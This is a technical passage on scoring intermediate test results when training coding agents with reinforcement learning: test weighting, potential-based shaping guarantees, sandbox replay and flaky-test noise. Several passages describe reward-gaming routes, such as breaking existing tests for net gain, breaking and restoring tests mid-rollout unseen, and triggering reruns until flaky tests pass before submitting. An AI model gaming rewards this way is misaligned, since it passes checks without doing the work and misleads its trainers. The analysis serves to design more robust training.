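In the pandas case, suppose that the block-construction test and the four shared tests are P2P and the other four are F2P. Patch A repairs three of the four F2P tests and breaks one of the five P2P tests, so its verification potential is 0.75 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.55. Patch B repairs one F2P test and breaks no P2P tests, so its potential is 0.25. The harmonic means are 0.77 for patch A and 0.40 for patch B. Patch A scores higher under both rules, as it does under the raw pass fraction, because three of the four F2P tests check the same warning.

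### Giving hard tests more weight

Difficulty offers another basis for weights. If w_k is the weight of test k, and o_k is 1 when the test passes and 0 when it fails, the weighted score is

S = Σ w_k · o_k / Σ w_k

MiMo, a language model that Xiaomi released in 2025, learned to program partly from a reward that grouped tests by difficulty and gave partial credit accordingly. Xiaomi did not publish all the details, so Li and colleagues built an approximation for their study of competitive programming. They had three models of different ability attempt each problem and recorded how often each test passed, counting the stronger models' results more heavily. They then labelled roughly the hardest third of each problem's tests hard, the easiest third easy and the rest medium, and gave harder tests larger weights. The exceptions were problems where every test passed at least 90% of the time, whose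 tests they all labelled easy, and problems where every test passed at most 10% of the time, whose tests they all labelled hard.

Xu and colleagues adapted this method to repositories with weights of 1, 2 and 3. On the task with 4 F2P and 200 P2P tests, if every sampled patch passes the P2P tests and few pass the F2P tests, each P2P test gets a weight of 1 and each F2P test a weight of 3. Because there are 50 times as many P2P tests, the F2P tests still make up only 12 of the 212 units of weight, or 5.7% of the score, compared with 2.0% under equal weights.

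*Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for competitive programming and calls it cardinality bias. The paper measures a test's difficulty by its pass rate ρ, the share of the model's current attempts that pass it. Before training, 53% of the problems in one large collection had pass rates above 0.8 on more than 90% of their tests. The average score of a group of attempts is the sum of w_k · ρ_k over all tests, where w_k is the weight of test k, so the many easy tests contribute most of the average. An attempt therefore beats the average mainly by passing more easy tests than the others.

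The trouble comes from easy tests that some rollouts still fail. A test that every rollout passes adds the same amount to every score and to the baseline, so it cancels out of the advantages. Xu and colleagues derive that, with a leave-one-out baseline, a test of weight w that k of n rollouts pass contributes an average of 2w · k(n − k) / (n(n − 1)) to the size of the advantages. With eight rollouts, that is 0.57w for a test that four pass, 0.25w for a test that seven pass and 0 for a test that all eight pass. A hundred tests that seven of eight rollouts pass can therefore easily outweigh one test that half of them pass.

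Wang and colleagues' method, VeRPO, divides each test's weight by the number of tests of similar difficulty:

w_k = exp(−αρ_k) / (N_k + δ), where N_k = Σ_j exp(−(ρ_k − ρ_j)² / 2σ²)

The numerator gives more weight to tests that few attempts pass. Wang and colleagues set α = 2. Each term in N_k is close to 1 for a test with nearly the same pass rate and close to 0 for a test with a very different one, so N_k roughly counts the tests of similar difficulty. The width σ sets how close pass rates must be to count as similar, and the tiny constant δ prevents division by zero.

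The paper illustrates the correction with 100 easy tests (ρ = 0.95) and 10 hard ones (ρ = 0.20). One program passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, and another passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones. With the numerator alone, an easy test weighs 0.150 and a hard one 0.670, so the first program scores higher, about 13.5 to 10.8. After the division, the weights are 0.0015 and 0.067, and the second program scores higher, 0.41 to 0.13.

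The formula was not designed for code that already works, so applying it to a repository can reward breaking existing behaviour. With the 200 P2P tests at ρ = 1 and the 4 F2P tests at ρ = 0.2, each F2P test weighs about 0.168 and all the P2P tests together weigh 0.135. An edit that repairs one F2P test and breaks every P2P test therefore increases the score. This problem doesn't arise in competitive programming, where a solution starts from nothing and there is no existing behaviour to protect.

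### Grouping tests that fail together

CodeLift has no labels for which tests check the same behaviour, so it infers this from results. The idea comes from mutation testing, in which programmers judge a test suite by how many deliberately faulty versions of a program it catches. CodeLift uses the patches the model has just written in place of the faulty versions. For each task it proceeds as follows:

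1. It runs every grading test on every final patch, usually eight patches.
2. It puts tests into the same group if they pass and fail on exactly the same patches.
3. It puts patches into the same group if they pass exactly the same tests.
4. For each test group g, it computes d_g, the share of patch groups that fail it, and sets the group's weight to w_g = d_g / Σ d_h, where the sum runs over all test groups.

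A patch's score is the sum of the weights of the test groups it passes. A hundred tests that always fail together therefore have the same influence as a single test with the same results, which corrects multiplicity imbalance. Tests that every patch passes get a weight of 0, however many there are, so most P2P tests and most easy ones don't affect the score.

Suppose eight rollouts attempt the task with 4 F2P and 200 P2P tests. Six of the patches change no test result. One repairs the first F2P test, and one repairs that test and breaks a P2P test. There are three patch groups, and the test groups are:

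| Test group | Patch groups that fail it | d | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First F2P test | 1 of 3 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| Other three F2P tests | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| The P2P test that one patch broke | 1 of 3 | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| Other 199 P2P tests | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 |

The six unchanged patches score 0.2 and the clean repair scores 0.4. The repair with a regression also scores 0.2, because the regression exactly cancels the repair. SWE-MILE's formula gives this patch +0.1475. The choice between the two methods depends on how heavily a trainer wants to penalize the regression.

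More than half of the weight is on three F2P tests that no final patch passes. These tests can't help rank the final patches, but they matter for intermediate states. If a rollout passes one of the three and later fails it, CodeLift gives the state where it passed a third of the group's weight, or 0.2.

The 199 tests with no weight cause the opposite problem. An agent could break all of them in the middle of a rollout and repair them before submitting, and the potential would not change. This is because a P2P test gets weight only if some final patch has broken it.

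Grouping by results also depends on a small sample. Tests of unrelated behaviours fall into one group if they happen to have the same results on all eight patches, as the three F2P tests above do. Xu and colleagues recompute the groups whenever the task returns in training, so tests separate once some patch passes one and fails another.

The same recomputation moves weight towards tests that are currently hard for the model. Xu and colleagues tracked test groups whose members stayed the same from one third of training to the next, which gave 11,216 pairs. The average weight fell from 0.460 to 0.434 for groups that more rollouts passed than before, and rose from 0.395 to 0.471 for groups that fewer passed. A group's weight can also change when its own results don't, because the weights of all groups must sum to 1.

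A test's difficulty is still only a proxy for its importance. If a hidden test checks the exact wording of an error message, which the issue never mentions, almost every patch will fail it, so it will receive a large weight under CodeLift, VeRPO or any other rule that rewards rarely passed tests.

### What the weights do to the guarantee

The rules differ in when they set the weights, and this decides how the invariance guarantee applies.

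| Rule | Where the weights come from | Change during training? | Depend on the rollout being scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass fraction, harmonic mean, SWE-MILE | The designer | No | No |
| Fixed difficulty weights | Test results gathered before training | No | No |
| VeRPO | The current group of attempts | Yes | Yes |
| CodeLift | The current group of final patches | Yes | Yes |

Fixed weights of any size satisfy the guarantee if the trainer sets the final potential to 0. The shaping rewards then add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, and the weights affect only how that sum is divided among the steps. SWE-MILE's unclipped formula would therefore satisfy the guarantee as the pass fraction does, even though it penalizes some regressions more than others.

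If the trainer keeps the final potential, the weights become part of the goal. Consider two approaches to the task with 4 F2P and 200 P2P tests. The cautious one always repairs three F2P tests and never the fourth. The ambitious one repairs all four with probability 0.1 and otherwise changes nothing. Neither breaks any test. Let the trainer multiply the shaping rewards by 0.2, SWE-MILE's weight for the verification potential, and add them to the binary reward:

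| Potential | Final potential | Cautious | Ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass fraction | Kept | 0.003 | 0.100 |
| SWE-MILE | Kept | 0.150 | 0.120 |
| Pass fraction | 0 | −0.196 | −0.096 |
| SWE-MILE | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |

If the final potential is kept, changing only the test weights reverses which approach is best. If the final potential is set to 0, the ambitious approach leads by 0.1 under both rules, as it does under the binary reward. This sum doesn't describe SWE-MILE's training exactly, because SWE-MILE adds its step rewards to the advantages of individual actions. But its step reward is the plain change in potential, with nothing deducted at submission, so the guarantee does not cover it. CodeLift departs further because its weighted score replaces the binary reward.

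Weights that change during training turn the potential into a function of time as well as state. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives if the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t′ the time at which it arrives in s′. The terms cancel as before, because the potential that the agent receives on arriving in a state is the potential that it gives up on leaving. They also showed that Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial values fails for potentials that change over time. Such a potential is no longer just a first guess.

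If the weights change during a rollout, the trainer has to store the value each state had when the agent reached it. Suppose a state is worth 0.5 when the agent arrives, and new weights then raise its value to 0.7. If the agent reads a file next, the correct shaping reward with γ = 1 is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, although nothing in the repository changed. A trainer who recomputes both values with the new weights gives a reward of 0 for that step, so the rollout's total is 0.2 too low. The size of the error depends on which state the agent was in when the weights changed, so it doesn't cancel when rollouts are compared. The trainer can avoid this error by scoring each whole rollout with a single set of weights, as VeRPO and CodeLift do, and refitting only between updates.

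But VeRPO and CodeLift fit their weights to a group of attempts that includes the one they are scoring, and Devlin and Kudenko's proof doesn't cover this. In the example with eight patches, if the last rollout had repaired the first F2P test without breaking anything, only two patch groups would remain and the P2P test would lose its weight. The six unchanged patches would then score 0 instead of 0.2, although their code is the same.

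This undermines the guarantee even when the final potential is 0. The starting repository has a potential of 0.2 if the last rollout breaks the P2P test and 0 if it doesn't, so the sum −Φ(s₀) depends on the agent's actions. The leave-one-out baseline has the same problem. The mean score of the other seven rollouts is 0.23 if the last one breaks the test and 0.05 if it doesn't, but the estimate is unbiased only if a rollout can't influence its own baseline. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring rule depends on the rollout's own outcome, and describe what they optimise as a surrogate for success.

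A trainer could remove the dependence by fitting each rollout's weights on the other seven rollouts. This would restore the guarantee, provided the final potential is 0 and the sum includes the binary reward. But in the example, none of the other seven patches breaks the P2P test, so the test would have a weight of 0 when the trainer scores the last rollout, and the step that broke it would receive no penalty from the shaping term. Only the binary reward at the end would reflect the regression.

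## Running the tests during a rollout

These scoring rules can reward single steps only if the trainer has test results for intermediate states of the repository during a rollout. A probe is one run of the grading tests on one of these states. Probes take time, so the trainer has to choose when to run them.

### Three schedules

A trainer can probe after every edit, after each test run that the agent starts itself, or only at the end. In the earlier ten-test rollout, three edits took the agent from 7 passing tests to 9, then 6, then 10. Suppose the agent ran its own tests after the first and third edits. With γ = 1, the three schedules give these shaping rewards:

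| Schedule | Probes | First edit | Second edit | Third edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every edit | 3 | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| After the agent's own test runs | 2 | +0.2 | +0.1, shared with the third | +0.1, shared with the second |
| Only at the end | 1 | +0.3, shared by all | +0.3, shared by all | +0.3, shared by all |

Every row sums to 0.3 because the intermediate potentials cancel wherever the trainer measures them. Only the first schedule shows that the second edit did damage.

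In a NumPy task that Xu and colleagues recorded, the agent had to make a version parser accept numbers such as 10.0.1. Its first patch passed all eight tests, but it then rewrote the whole pattern and broke five of them. A trainer who tests only the final patch sees 3 passes out of 8 and penalises the first patch along with the rewrite.

Running the tests after every edit also shows when the agent finished the work. Cui and colleagues use this to set the reward for rollouts that hit the turn or context limit with a correct patch. The reward is the turn at which the verification potential first reached 1, divided by the total number of turns. An agent that finishes at turn 60 and continues until turn 200 gets 0.3.

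### Testing in a second sandbox

If the trainer runs the probes in the agent's own sandbox, the agent has to wait for them. SWE-MILE avoids this with a second sandbox:

1. The system starts two sandboxes with identical contents. The agent works in the first one.
2. Before and after each action, the system computes a hash of the repository, a short fingerprint that changes when the files change.
3. If the hash is the same, the system carries the previous test results forward, so the action earns no verification reward.
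4. If the hash is different, the system adds the action to a queue.
5. The second sandbox repeats the queued actions in their original order and runs the grading tests after each one, while the agent continues with its next turn.
6. When the rollout ends, the system waits for the queue to empty and then computes the step rewards.

The late results do no harm, because the training algorithm needs the step rewards only when it updates the model.

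The hash detects edits however the agent makes them, including a shell command that rewrites ten files at once, but only in the files it covers. *Before the First Edit?* (2026), a study of when guidance reaches coding agents, hashes only regular Python files, so it misses changes to other files and to symbolic links. If a trainer did the same, an edit to a configuration file could break tests, and the drop in potential would be attributed to the next Python edit. Its hash also misses a write that the agent reverts within the same action, but this doesn't matter for a potential, since the files are the same before and after.

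A hash that covers every file in the repository triggers unnecessary probes. Xu and colleagues instruct their agent to write a script inside the repository that reproduces the bug, and under SWE-MILE's schedule this script would trigger a probe. Cui and colleagues tell their agent to put temporary scripts outside the repository.

Cui and colleagues report the costs for two kinds of training (the per-rollout figures follow from their totals):

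| | Fixing issues | Writing whole repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 9,600 | 2,814 |
| Probes | 38,330 | 74,673 |
| Turns per rollout | 47 | 112 |
| Probes per rollout | 4.0 | 26.5 |
| Test time per probe | 7.31 s | 308.77 s |
| Test time per rollout | 29 s | 2.3 hours |

On issue tasks, about one turn in twelve triggers a probe. Repeating the edit takes another 1.79 seconds, so a probe takes about 9 seconds. An agent that waited for each probe would wait 36 seconds per rollout, but the probes run in parallel with the agent, so the added waiting averages only 2.07 seconds. A turn takes 6 to 7 seconds, so most probes finish within two turns of the edit. The tests also run on CPUs that would otherwise be mostly idle while the GPUs run and update the model.

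### When a probe takes five minutes

The agent also edits far more often on whole-repository tasks. A single extra sandbox would need 2.3 hours to run the tests for a rollout in which the agent works for 29 minutes.

Cui and colleagues therefore give each rollout four extra sandboxes. Each sandbox replays the agent's edits up to a different state and runs the tests there, and the system puts the results back in order. This still leaves about 34 minutes of testing per rollout, so testing may continue after the agent has finished, while other rollouts in the batch are running. The test queue was empty for 35% of rollouts when the agent finished and for 96% when the batch finished.

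The system also merges probes. If consecutive edits change exactly the same set of files, the second sandbox repeats all the edits but runs the tests only once, after the last one. The system then divides the net change in potential equally among the edits. Merging saved 2.94 probes per rollout, or about 10%.

The equal split loses information about the individual edits. Suppose three merged edits fix five tests, break four and fix two. The net change is three tests, so each edit gets credit for one, including the edit that broke four. The sum over the rollout is still correct, but the split implies a value for the state after the first edit that depends on what the agent does next. A potential can't depend on later actions, so the invariance guarantee doesn't cover choices made inside a merged group.

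Merging can also help because programmers often make one change in several steps. In another task that Xu and colleagues recorded, from the web library aiohttp, the agent added a check that used a name it had not imported. The number of passing tests fell from 65 to 63 out of 66, then rose to 66 when the agent added the import. If an agent made these two edits back to back in the same file, a merged probe would show only the rise from 65 to 66.

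### Snapshots at the agent's own test runs

CodeLift saves all the agent's changes so far as a patch each time a test command finishes, whether or not it succeeded, and later runs the hidden tests on that patch. Xu and colleagues reason that an agent running tests may be checking whether its edits already work, so its code at that moment is a candidate submission. CodeLift recognises common Python test runners, the commands `make test` and `make check`, and shell scripts that run tests. It saves an average of 2.35 patches per rollout in addition to the final one.

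The output of the agent's own tests never enters the score. The agent chooses which tests to run and may have written them itself, so a test that checks nothing would count as progress. The agent's test command only marks the moment for a snapshot. (Keeping the agent from changing the hidden tests is a separate problem.)

CodeLift splits the rollout at a snapshot only if the hidden test results changed. In the aiohttp task, the snapshot with the missing import failed every test that carried weight, so it scored 0. Every action up to that point received a negative advantage, including the reading and the version check that remained in the final patch. Running the tests after every edit would have confined the negative advantage to one action.

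Few snapshots affect the credit. In 210 training batches, Xu and colleagues counted 1,047 intermediate slices, the stretches of a rollout before the final one that get their own credit. That is about one slice per hundred rollouts if every batch held its full 512. A run with the same scoring rule but no snapshot credit produced 5,741 intermediate slices.

The difference may arise because the agent learned to break less code along the way, or because it learned not to run tests while its code was half-finished, when a test run could lower its credit. Xu and colleagues find fewer and smaller regressions late in CodeLift's run than in the other run. However, they count regressions between these same snapshots, so an agent that tested less often would also appear to cause fewer. Probes after every edit would distinguish the two explanations.

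### When replay reaches a different state

SWE-MILE assumes exact replay, meaning that the same edits from the same starting point produce the same files and test results. Cui and colleagues argue that this usually holds for software in a controlled sandbox but not for websites, which can change between visits. When the replayer in *Before the First Edit?* repeated recorded agent actions without calling the model, 236 of 240 records reproduced exactly the same output text.

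Network access is one cause of failure. If an agent's command installs the latest version of a package, the second sandbox may get a newer version a few minutes later. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, train agents by restoring intermediate states and trying a different action, so they also depend on replay. They send package installations through a mirror that freezes every version. For tests that make web requests, they record the responses in advance and exclude a task if a later request doesn't match the recording. They also drop tasks whose reference solution gives different test results across three runs, which removed 6.8% of the candidates from one collection and 9.4% from another.

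The second sandbox can also lack state that the agent created outside the repository, such as background processes. If the agent starts a database server and then edits code that needs it, the tests in the second sandbox can't connect, because starting the server doesn't change the repository's files and SWE-MILE never queues that action. Packages installed outside the repository and environment variables are missing for the same reason. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026), which rebuilds old software versions to test agents, notes that neither a package list nor the final test command captures all such conditions.

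Repeating every action would solve part of this, but slowly. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured 14.2 seconds to restore a sandbox by copying its files and replaying earlier actions, with the replay taking 51% of that time. A trainer could also copy the running sandbox and run a probe in the copy. *Planarian* (2026) saves the running processes along with the file system, and *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) clones a live container with its memory and network state, though both systems serve agents that explore several alternatives.

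Whether the probe should include this extra state depends on how the final patch is graded. If the grader applies the patch to a clean repository, as in the SWE-Master pipeline, the agent's database server won't be there. A probe that includes the server could give a potential of 1 to a patch whose binary reward is 0, so the trainer should test each intermediate patch on a clean copy too. If the grader runs in the agent's own sandbox, the probe needs a copy of that sandbox.

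To test how much imperfect replay matters, Li and colleagues replaced the output of some replayed steps with output from other runs. The share of benchmark tasks solved fell from 36.2% with no replacement to 35.6% at 5% replacement and 34.8% at 10%, still above the 33.4% from ordinary training. These are results from single training runs, and the injected errors were random, whereas a missing server produces the same error every time, which averaging over more replays doesn't remove.

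A safeguard that takes little compute is to compare the hashes of the two sandboxes after each replayed edit and discard the probe if they differ. This detects differences in files, but not a missing server.

### Timeouts, crashes and tests that never ran

A probe should return one result for every grading test. When many results are missing, the cause may be the agent's code or the machine.

A test runner such as pytest first imports each test file to find its tests, a step known as collection. If the import fails, none of the tests in that file run. A trainer who divides the number of passing tests by the number that ran may then reward an edit that breaks the code. In the date-parser task, 36 of 40 tests pass at the start. If the four F2P tests are in a file of their own and an edit makes that file impossible to import, the fraction rises from 36/40 to 36/36. The trainer should therefore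 set the list of 40 tests in advance and count a missing one as a failure. If a syntax error then stops every file from importing, the potential correctly falls to 0, and it recovers when the agent corrects the error.

A crash ends the test process, so the tests after it never run. If an edit makes the tenth of the 40 tests crash the process and the first nine pass, the pass fraction drops from 0.9 to 0.225, although the edit may have broken only one test. If each test file runs in its own process, a crash stops only the later tests in that file. The trainer should use the same procedure for probes and for the final grading, so that a potential of 1 still means a binary reward of 1.

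A timeout may come from an infinite loop in the agent's code or from an overloaded machine, and parallel probes make overload more likely. A time limit for each test prevents one hanging test from blocking the others. To find the cause, the trainer can rerun the probe and test the starting repository in the same sandbox. If the starting repository times out too, the machine is at fault.

A test run that fails because of the sandbox should not count against the code. *Knowledge as Code* (2026), which reruns old commands from coding-agent sessions, sets aside any rerun that fails for this reason. When the pass fraction is used as a potential, the equivalent is to discard the failed run and carry the previous results forward. The next run that completes then covers both the edit that was missed and the one after it, so the rewards still sum to the correct total over the rollout.

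Recording the failed probe as 0 instead would give one harmless edit in the date-parser task a reward of −0.9 and the next edit +0.9. These errors don't cancel under SWE-MILE's capped rule for whole repositories, where the agent loses 0.6 if hundreds of tests seem to fail and regains only 0.3 when they recover.

If the sandbox fails, the trainer can rebuild it. *MindForge* (2026), a training pipeline for small models, returns to the last healthy step after an interruption, repeats the recorded tool calls without calling the model, and continues from there. If the last probe of a rollout fails, the final grading can supply the missing results because it tests the same files.

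## Flaky tests and noise in the potential

A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on another with the same code, even when the sandbox works and every test runs to the end. Flaky tests make the potential noisy, so the agent may lose reward for an edit that broke nothing or gain reward for one that fixed nothing.

### Why results change when the code doesn't

Li and colleagues list three sources of randomness in test results. Some tests depend on the clock, a random seed or the order in which the tests run. Others depend on a network service whose responses change. In the rest, the result depends on which file or thread operation finishes first. Most of the tasks they rejected from SWE-Gym, a public collection of Python repository tasks, had tests that relied on the order in which Python iterates over a set, its randomised hash values or a hidden time-zone conversion.

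The date parser could easily have a P2P test that parses "today" in one time zone and compares the result with the machine's date in another. The test would pass for most of the day and fail for a few hours each night. Every probe during those hours would show a regression, whatever the agent had edited, and rerunning the test a minute later would give the same wrong result.

### How often it happens

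*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) summarises earlier research that found 2–16% of test failures in large software projects to be flaky. A trainer needs to know how often a test that should pass fails, which can't be inferred from this share. If a project's tests rarely fail for a real reason, even very rare flaky failures can make up a large share of all failures.

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, repeatedly tested the same patches, which is closer to what a trainer needs. They took 1,929 evaluations, each of one patch on one task, from the public archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program and compares the versions by how many tasks they solve on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of GitHub issues. They ran the tests on each patch six times, three with four CPUs and three with a quarter of one CPU, always in a fresh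 container without network access.

Only 2 of the 1,929 patches got mixed verdicts across the three runs with four CPUs, both on the same task from the documentation tool Sphinx. Cutting the CPU time changed the majority verdict only for those two patches.

Changes in the environment mattered more. For 23 patches (1.2%), all six runs contradicted the archived verdict. Seven of these contradictions followed a revision of the benchmark's list of required tests, and nine were on tasks whose tests fetch a web page that the isolated containers couldn't reach. The other seven were on one task from the web framework Django and had no clear cause. Those patches passed all 42 runs on the original machine and failed all 42 when a co-author repeated the study on a second one. On that second machine, rebuilt container images changed the majority verdict for another 16 patches. If a trainer spreads probes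 over many machines, the potential could therefore jump when consecutive probes run on different ones.

Two mixed verdicts in 1,929 is a low rate, but it probably understates the noise in a potential because it counts only whole verdicts. Of the patches, 1,160 had failed in the archive. Once one required test fails for a real reason, a flaky result in another can't change the verdict, but it does change the pass fraction. Most intermediate states in a rollout fail in this way.

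A flaky crash can also make every required test fail at once. In another part of the study, the reference solution for a task from Teleport, a remote-access program, crashed in one of three ordinary runs, and no required test passed. Ding and colleagues saw the same crash in one run each of two patches that had passed their other runs. A probe that hit this crash would measure a pass fraction of 0 for working code.

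### One failure in a thousand runs

Suppose a task has 4 F2P and 200 P2P tests, and each P2P test fails spuriously once in 1,000 runs, independently of the others. All 200 pass with probability 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82, so 18% of probes show a false regression. In a rollout with four probes, the average on SWE-MILE's issue tasks, the chance of at least one false regression is 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or 55%.

A well-kept benchmark is much less noisy than this task. At that failure rate, three runs of a correct patch would give mixed verdicts 45% of the time. Ding and colleagues' sample had 769 patches that passed in the archive, so about 340 should have had mixed verdicts if their tasks were as flaky as this one.

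Training collections are noisier. If all SWE-Gym tasks were equally noisy, the 6.8% rejected by Li and colleagues' three-run filter would imply a spurious result in about 2.3% of test runs. However, the filter changes the random seed and shuffles the test order, so ordinary probes should vary less. The noise is also unlikely to be spread evenly, so the 18% is better treated as what a bad task might look like.

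The fixed 0.1 that SWE-MILE subtracts for any regression makes each false one expensive:

| Event | Change in pass fraction | Change in SWE-MILE's verification potential |
|---|---|---|
| One P2P test fails spuriously | −0.005 | −0.1025 |
| The agent breaks 20 P2P tests | −0.098 | −0.15 |
| The agent repairs one F2P test | +0.005 | +0.25 |
| Average error when nothing is broken | −0.001 | −0.019 |

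A spurious failure changes SWE-MILE's potential 21 times as much as it changes the pass fraction. Under SWE-MILE, its penalty is two-thirds of the penalty for really breaking 20 tests, compared with a twentieth under the pass fraction. The formula that Cui and colleagues use gives the same result for a single real regression and a single flaky failure. The pass fraction is worse at preserving the reward for a repair, since a spurious failure cancels all of it, compared with 41% under SWE-MILE.

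The noise also weakens the penalty for real regressions. Without noise, breaking a first P2P test lowers the reading by 0.1025. With noise, the fixed 0.1 penalty already applies in 18% of probes of undamaged code, so the same break lowers the average reading by about 0.084 (0.082 from the fixed part and 0.0025 from the proportional part). With 1,000 P2P tests, 63% of probes would show a false regression, and a real one would lower the average by about 0.037.

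These figures assume that failures are independent. If the same failures came in clusters, as in the Teleport crash, false regressions would be rarer but larger, and the fixed penalty would add much less to the total error.

When a rule computes test weights from a group of patches, flaky tests can also change the weights. CodeLift gives weight to a P2P test only if at least one final patch fails it. Evaluating eight final patches takes 1,600 P2P test runs, so at this failure rate 80% of groups contain at least one spurious failure. Suppose six patches change nothing and two repair the same F2P test. Without noise, the six score 0 and the two score 0.33. If one P2P test fails spuriously on one of the six, that test receives a sixth of the total weight. The other five unchanged patches then score 0.17 and the one with the spurious failure scores 0, although all six contain the same code.

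### Reusing a reading or measuring again

The effect of a wrong reading on the rest of the rollout depends on how the trainer computes the differences. In the earlier ten-test rollout, three edits took the agent from 7 passing tests to 9, then 6, then 10. Suppose a test fails spuriously in the probe after the first edit, so the probe reports 8 instead of 9. The trainer can use the 8 as both the "after" value for the first edit and the "before" value for the second, or it can rerun the tests before the second edit and get the correct 9.

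| Method | First edit | Second edit | Third edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.4 | 0.3 |
| One reading used for both steps | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.4 | 0.3 |
| Fresh runs for each step | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 | 0.2 |

If the pass fraction measured after the first edit is reused as the baseline for the second, a flaky failure that takes 0.1 from the first edit's reward adds 0.1 to the second's. The total is right, though 0.1 of the credit goes to the wrong edit. If the tests are run again to get a new baseline, the lost 0.1 is not added to the second edit's reward, and the total stays too low.

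Suppose the errors in different readings are independent and each has variance σ². If the trainer uses each intermediate reading for both the edit before it and the edit after it, a rollout with n edits needs n + 1 readings. The intermediate errors cancel in the total shaping reward, leaving a variance of 2σ² from the first and last readings. If the trainer instead runs the tests again before and after every edit, it needs 2n readings and the variance is 2nσ². With four edits, reusing readings takes 5 test runs and gives a variance of 2σ², while measuring again takes 8 runs and gives 8σ². The trainer can also remove the first error from comparisons between rollouts by measuring the starting repository once per task and using that reading for every rollout.

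Reuse doesn't make the reward for an individual edit more accurate, since each difference contains two independent errors either way. An algorithm that credits actions separately still receives the misplaced 0.1. These errors average out over many rollouts, as long as the noise doesn't depend on the agent's actions.

### When the guarantee survives

The invariance guarantee can survive noise in two ways, both of which also require a final potential of 0.

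One condition for flaky tests to leave the best policy unchanged is that the expected measured pass fraction depends only on the state of the repository. The best policy depends on expected rewards, so the noise only replaces the true pass fraction with the average measured fraction. That average is also a function of the state, so it is a valid potential even though it is too low. The condition fails if the noise depends on when or how the agent reached the state. For example, an agent that leaves heavy background processes running could slow the tests down and cause timeouts.

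The other option is for the trainer to record one reading at each moment and use it for both neighbouring steps. The readings then cancel exactly, however wrong they are, for the same reason that they cancel when a potential changes over time. Only the first reading is left, which the trainer takes before the agent acts. This is the safer choice because it needs no assumption about where the noise comes from.

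If the trainer keeps the final potential, the error in the last reading stays in the total. For example, if one of eight rollouts that change nothing has a spurious failure in its last reading, its total with SWE-MILE's weight of 0.2 is −0.0205 and the others' totals are 0. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns this small difference into an advantage of −2.65 for that rollout and +0.38 for the others. One flaky test therefore produces advantages as large in magnitude as those from a single real success among eight attempts. Leave-one-out advantages without the division keep the error small.

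If the final potential is not set to 0, an agent that can see the readings can also exploit flaky tests. Suppose nine of ten tests always pass and the tenth passes half the time, so the average reading is 0.95. If the environment reports each reading and the trainer uses the last one as the final potential, the agent can add a blank line to a file to trigger a new test run and submit as soon as all ten tests pass. With up to four runs, the average final reading rises to 0.994 without any improvement in the code. Running the tests again after submission and using that result removes this gain, as does setting the final potential to 0.

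The agent may also cause the flakiness. In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) scanned Python test files from open-source pull requests for code patterns that often lead to flaky tests. Their flakiness indicator was 0.44 for files written by AI agents and 0.30 for files written by people. Agents used random values, the system clock and direct file access more than people did, and fixed delays less. The paper gives no flakiness rate confirmed by running the tests repeatedly.

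The agent's own tests don't count towards its reward, but its edits to the code could make the hidden tests flaky. A patch might leave a temporary file behind, for example, so that a test fails the first time and passes the second. The expected reading then depends on how many probes have already run, so fresh readings no longer satisfy the guarantee. Recorded readings still cancel, but if the trainer keeps the final potential, the agent has some control over the noise and can write code that passes by luck.

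### Noise in the binary reward

Spurious failures also affect the final grading, where shaping can't cancel them. In the example with 200 P2P tests, a correct patch would receive a binary reward of 0 in 18% of gradings. With SWE-MILE's weight, a false regression in one probe changes a step's reward by about 0.02, roughly one-fiftieth the size of an error in the binary reward.

If every correct patch had the same 18% chance of failing, and wrong patches never passed, every policy's expected reward would shrink by the same factor. The ranking of policies would stay the same, but training would be noisier. In a group of eight correct patches, all the leave-one-out advantages should be 0, but if one patch fails by chance, its advantage is −1 and the other seven get +0.14. The ranking can change if some correct patches fail by chance more often than others, as when a slower solution hits the time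 limit more often.

Wrong patches can also pass by luck. Ding and colleagues reran one Python patch that had officially failed, and it passed a single run after failing all the others, with no change to its configuration.

A trainer who can run the tests only a few extra times should therefore use those runs for the final grading. Repeating the final grading also reduces noise in the potential if the trainer keeps the potential's last value.

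### Remedies and their blind spots

The table compares five remedies on the task with 200 P2P tests. It assumes independent failures at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Remedy | Cost in test runs | Probes with a false regression | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject tasks whose reference solution gives varying results | 3 per task, once | 18% on noisy tasks that get through | Rare failures, and failures that only the agent's code triggers |
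| Quarantine flaky tests | Enough reruns to find them | Depends on which tests remain | Regressions in the behaviour those tests checked |
| Take the majority of three runs | 2 extra per probe | 0.06% | Causes that affect all three runs |
| Rerun only the tests that failed | A few tests per probe | 0.02% | Causes that affect both runs, and code that fails at random |
| Cache results by repository hash | Saves runs | 18% of new states | Wrong readings, which it preserves |

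The filter takes little compute but is poor at catching rare failures. Three reruns have a 97% chance (0.99³) of missing a test that fails 1% of the time, and catching it with 95% probability would take about 300 runs. Retrying until the reference solution passes is worse. Ding and colleagues mention a training pipeline that retries a failed run of the reference solution up to ten times. A task whose reference solution passes only half the time would get through this check more than 99.9% of the time, and about half of the agent's correct patches would then score 0.

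Quarantine removes a flaky test from the list and keeps the rest of the task. The trainer should remove the test from both the probes and the final grading before training starts. However, the agent can then break whatever that test checked without losing reward. If the test is one of only a few F2P tests, dropping the task may be better.

A majority vote of three runs is practical on issue tasks, where a probe takes about 7 seconds, but much less so when the agent writes a whole repository and a probe takes about 5 minutes. Voting also doesn't correct for causes that persist across runs. The seven Django patches would have passed all three runs on one machine and failed all three on the other.

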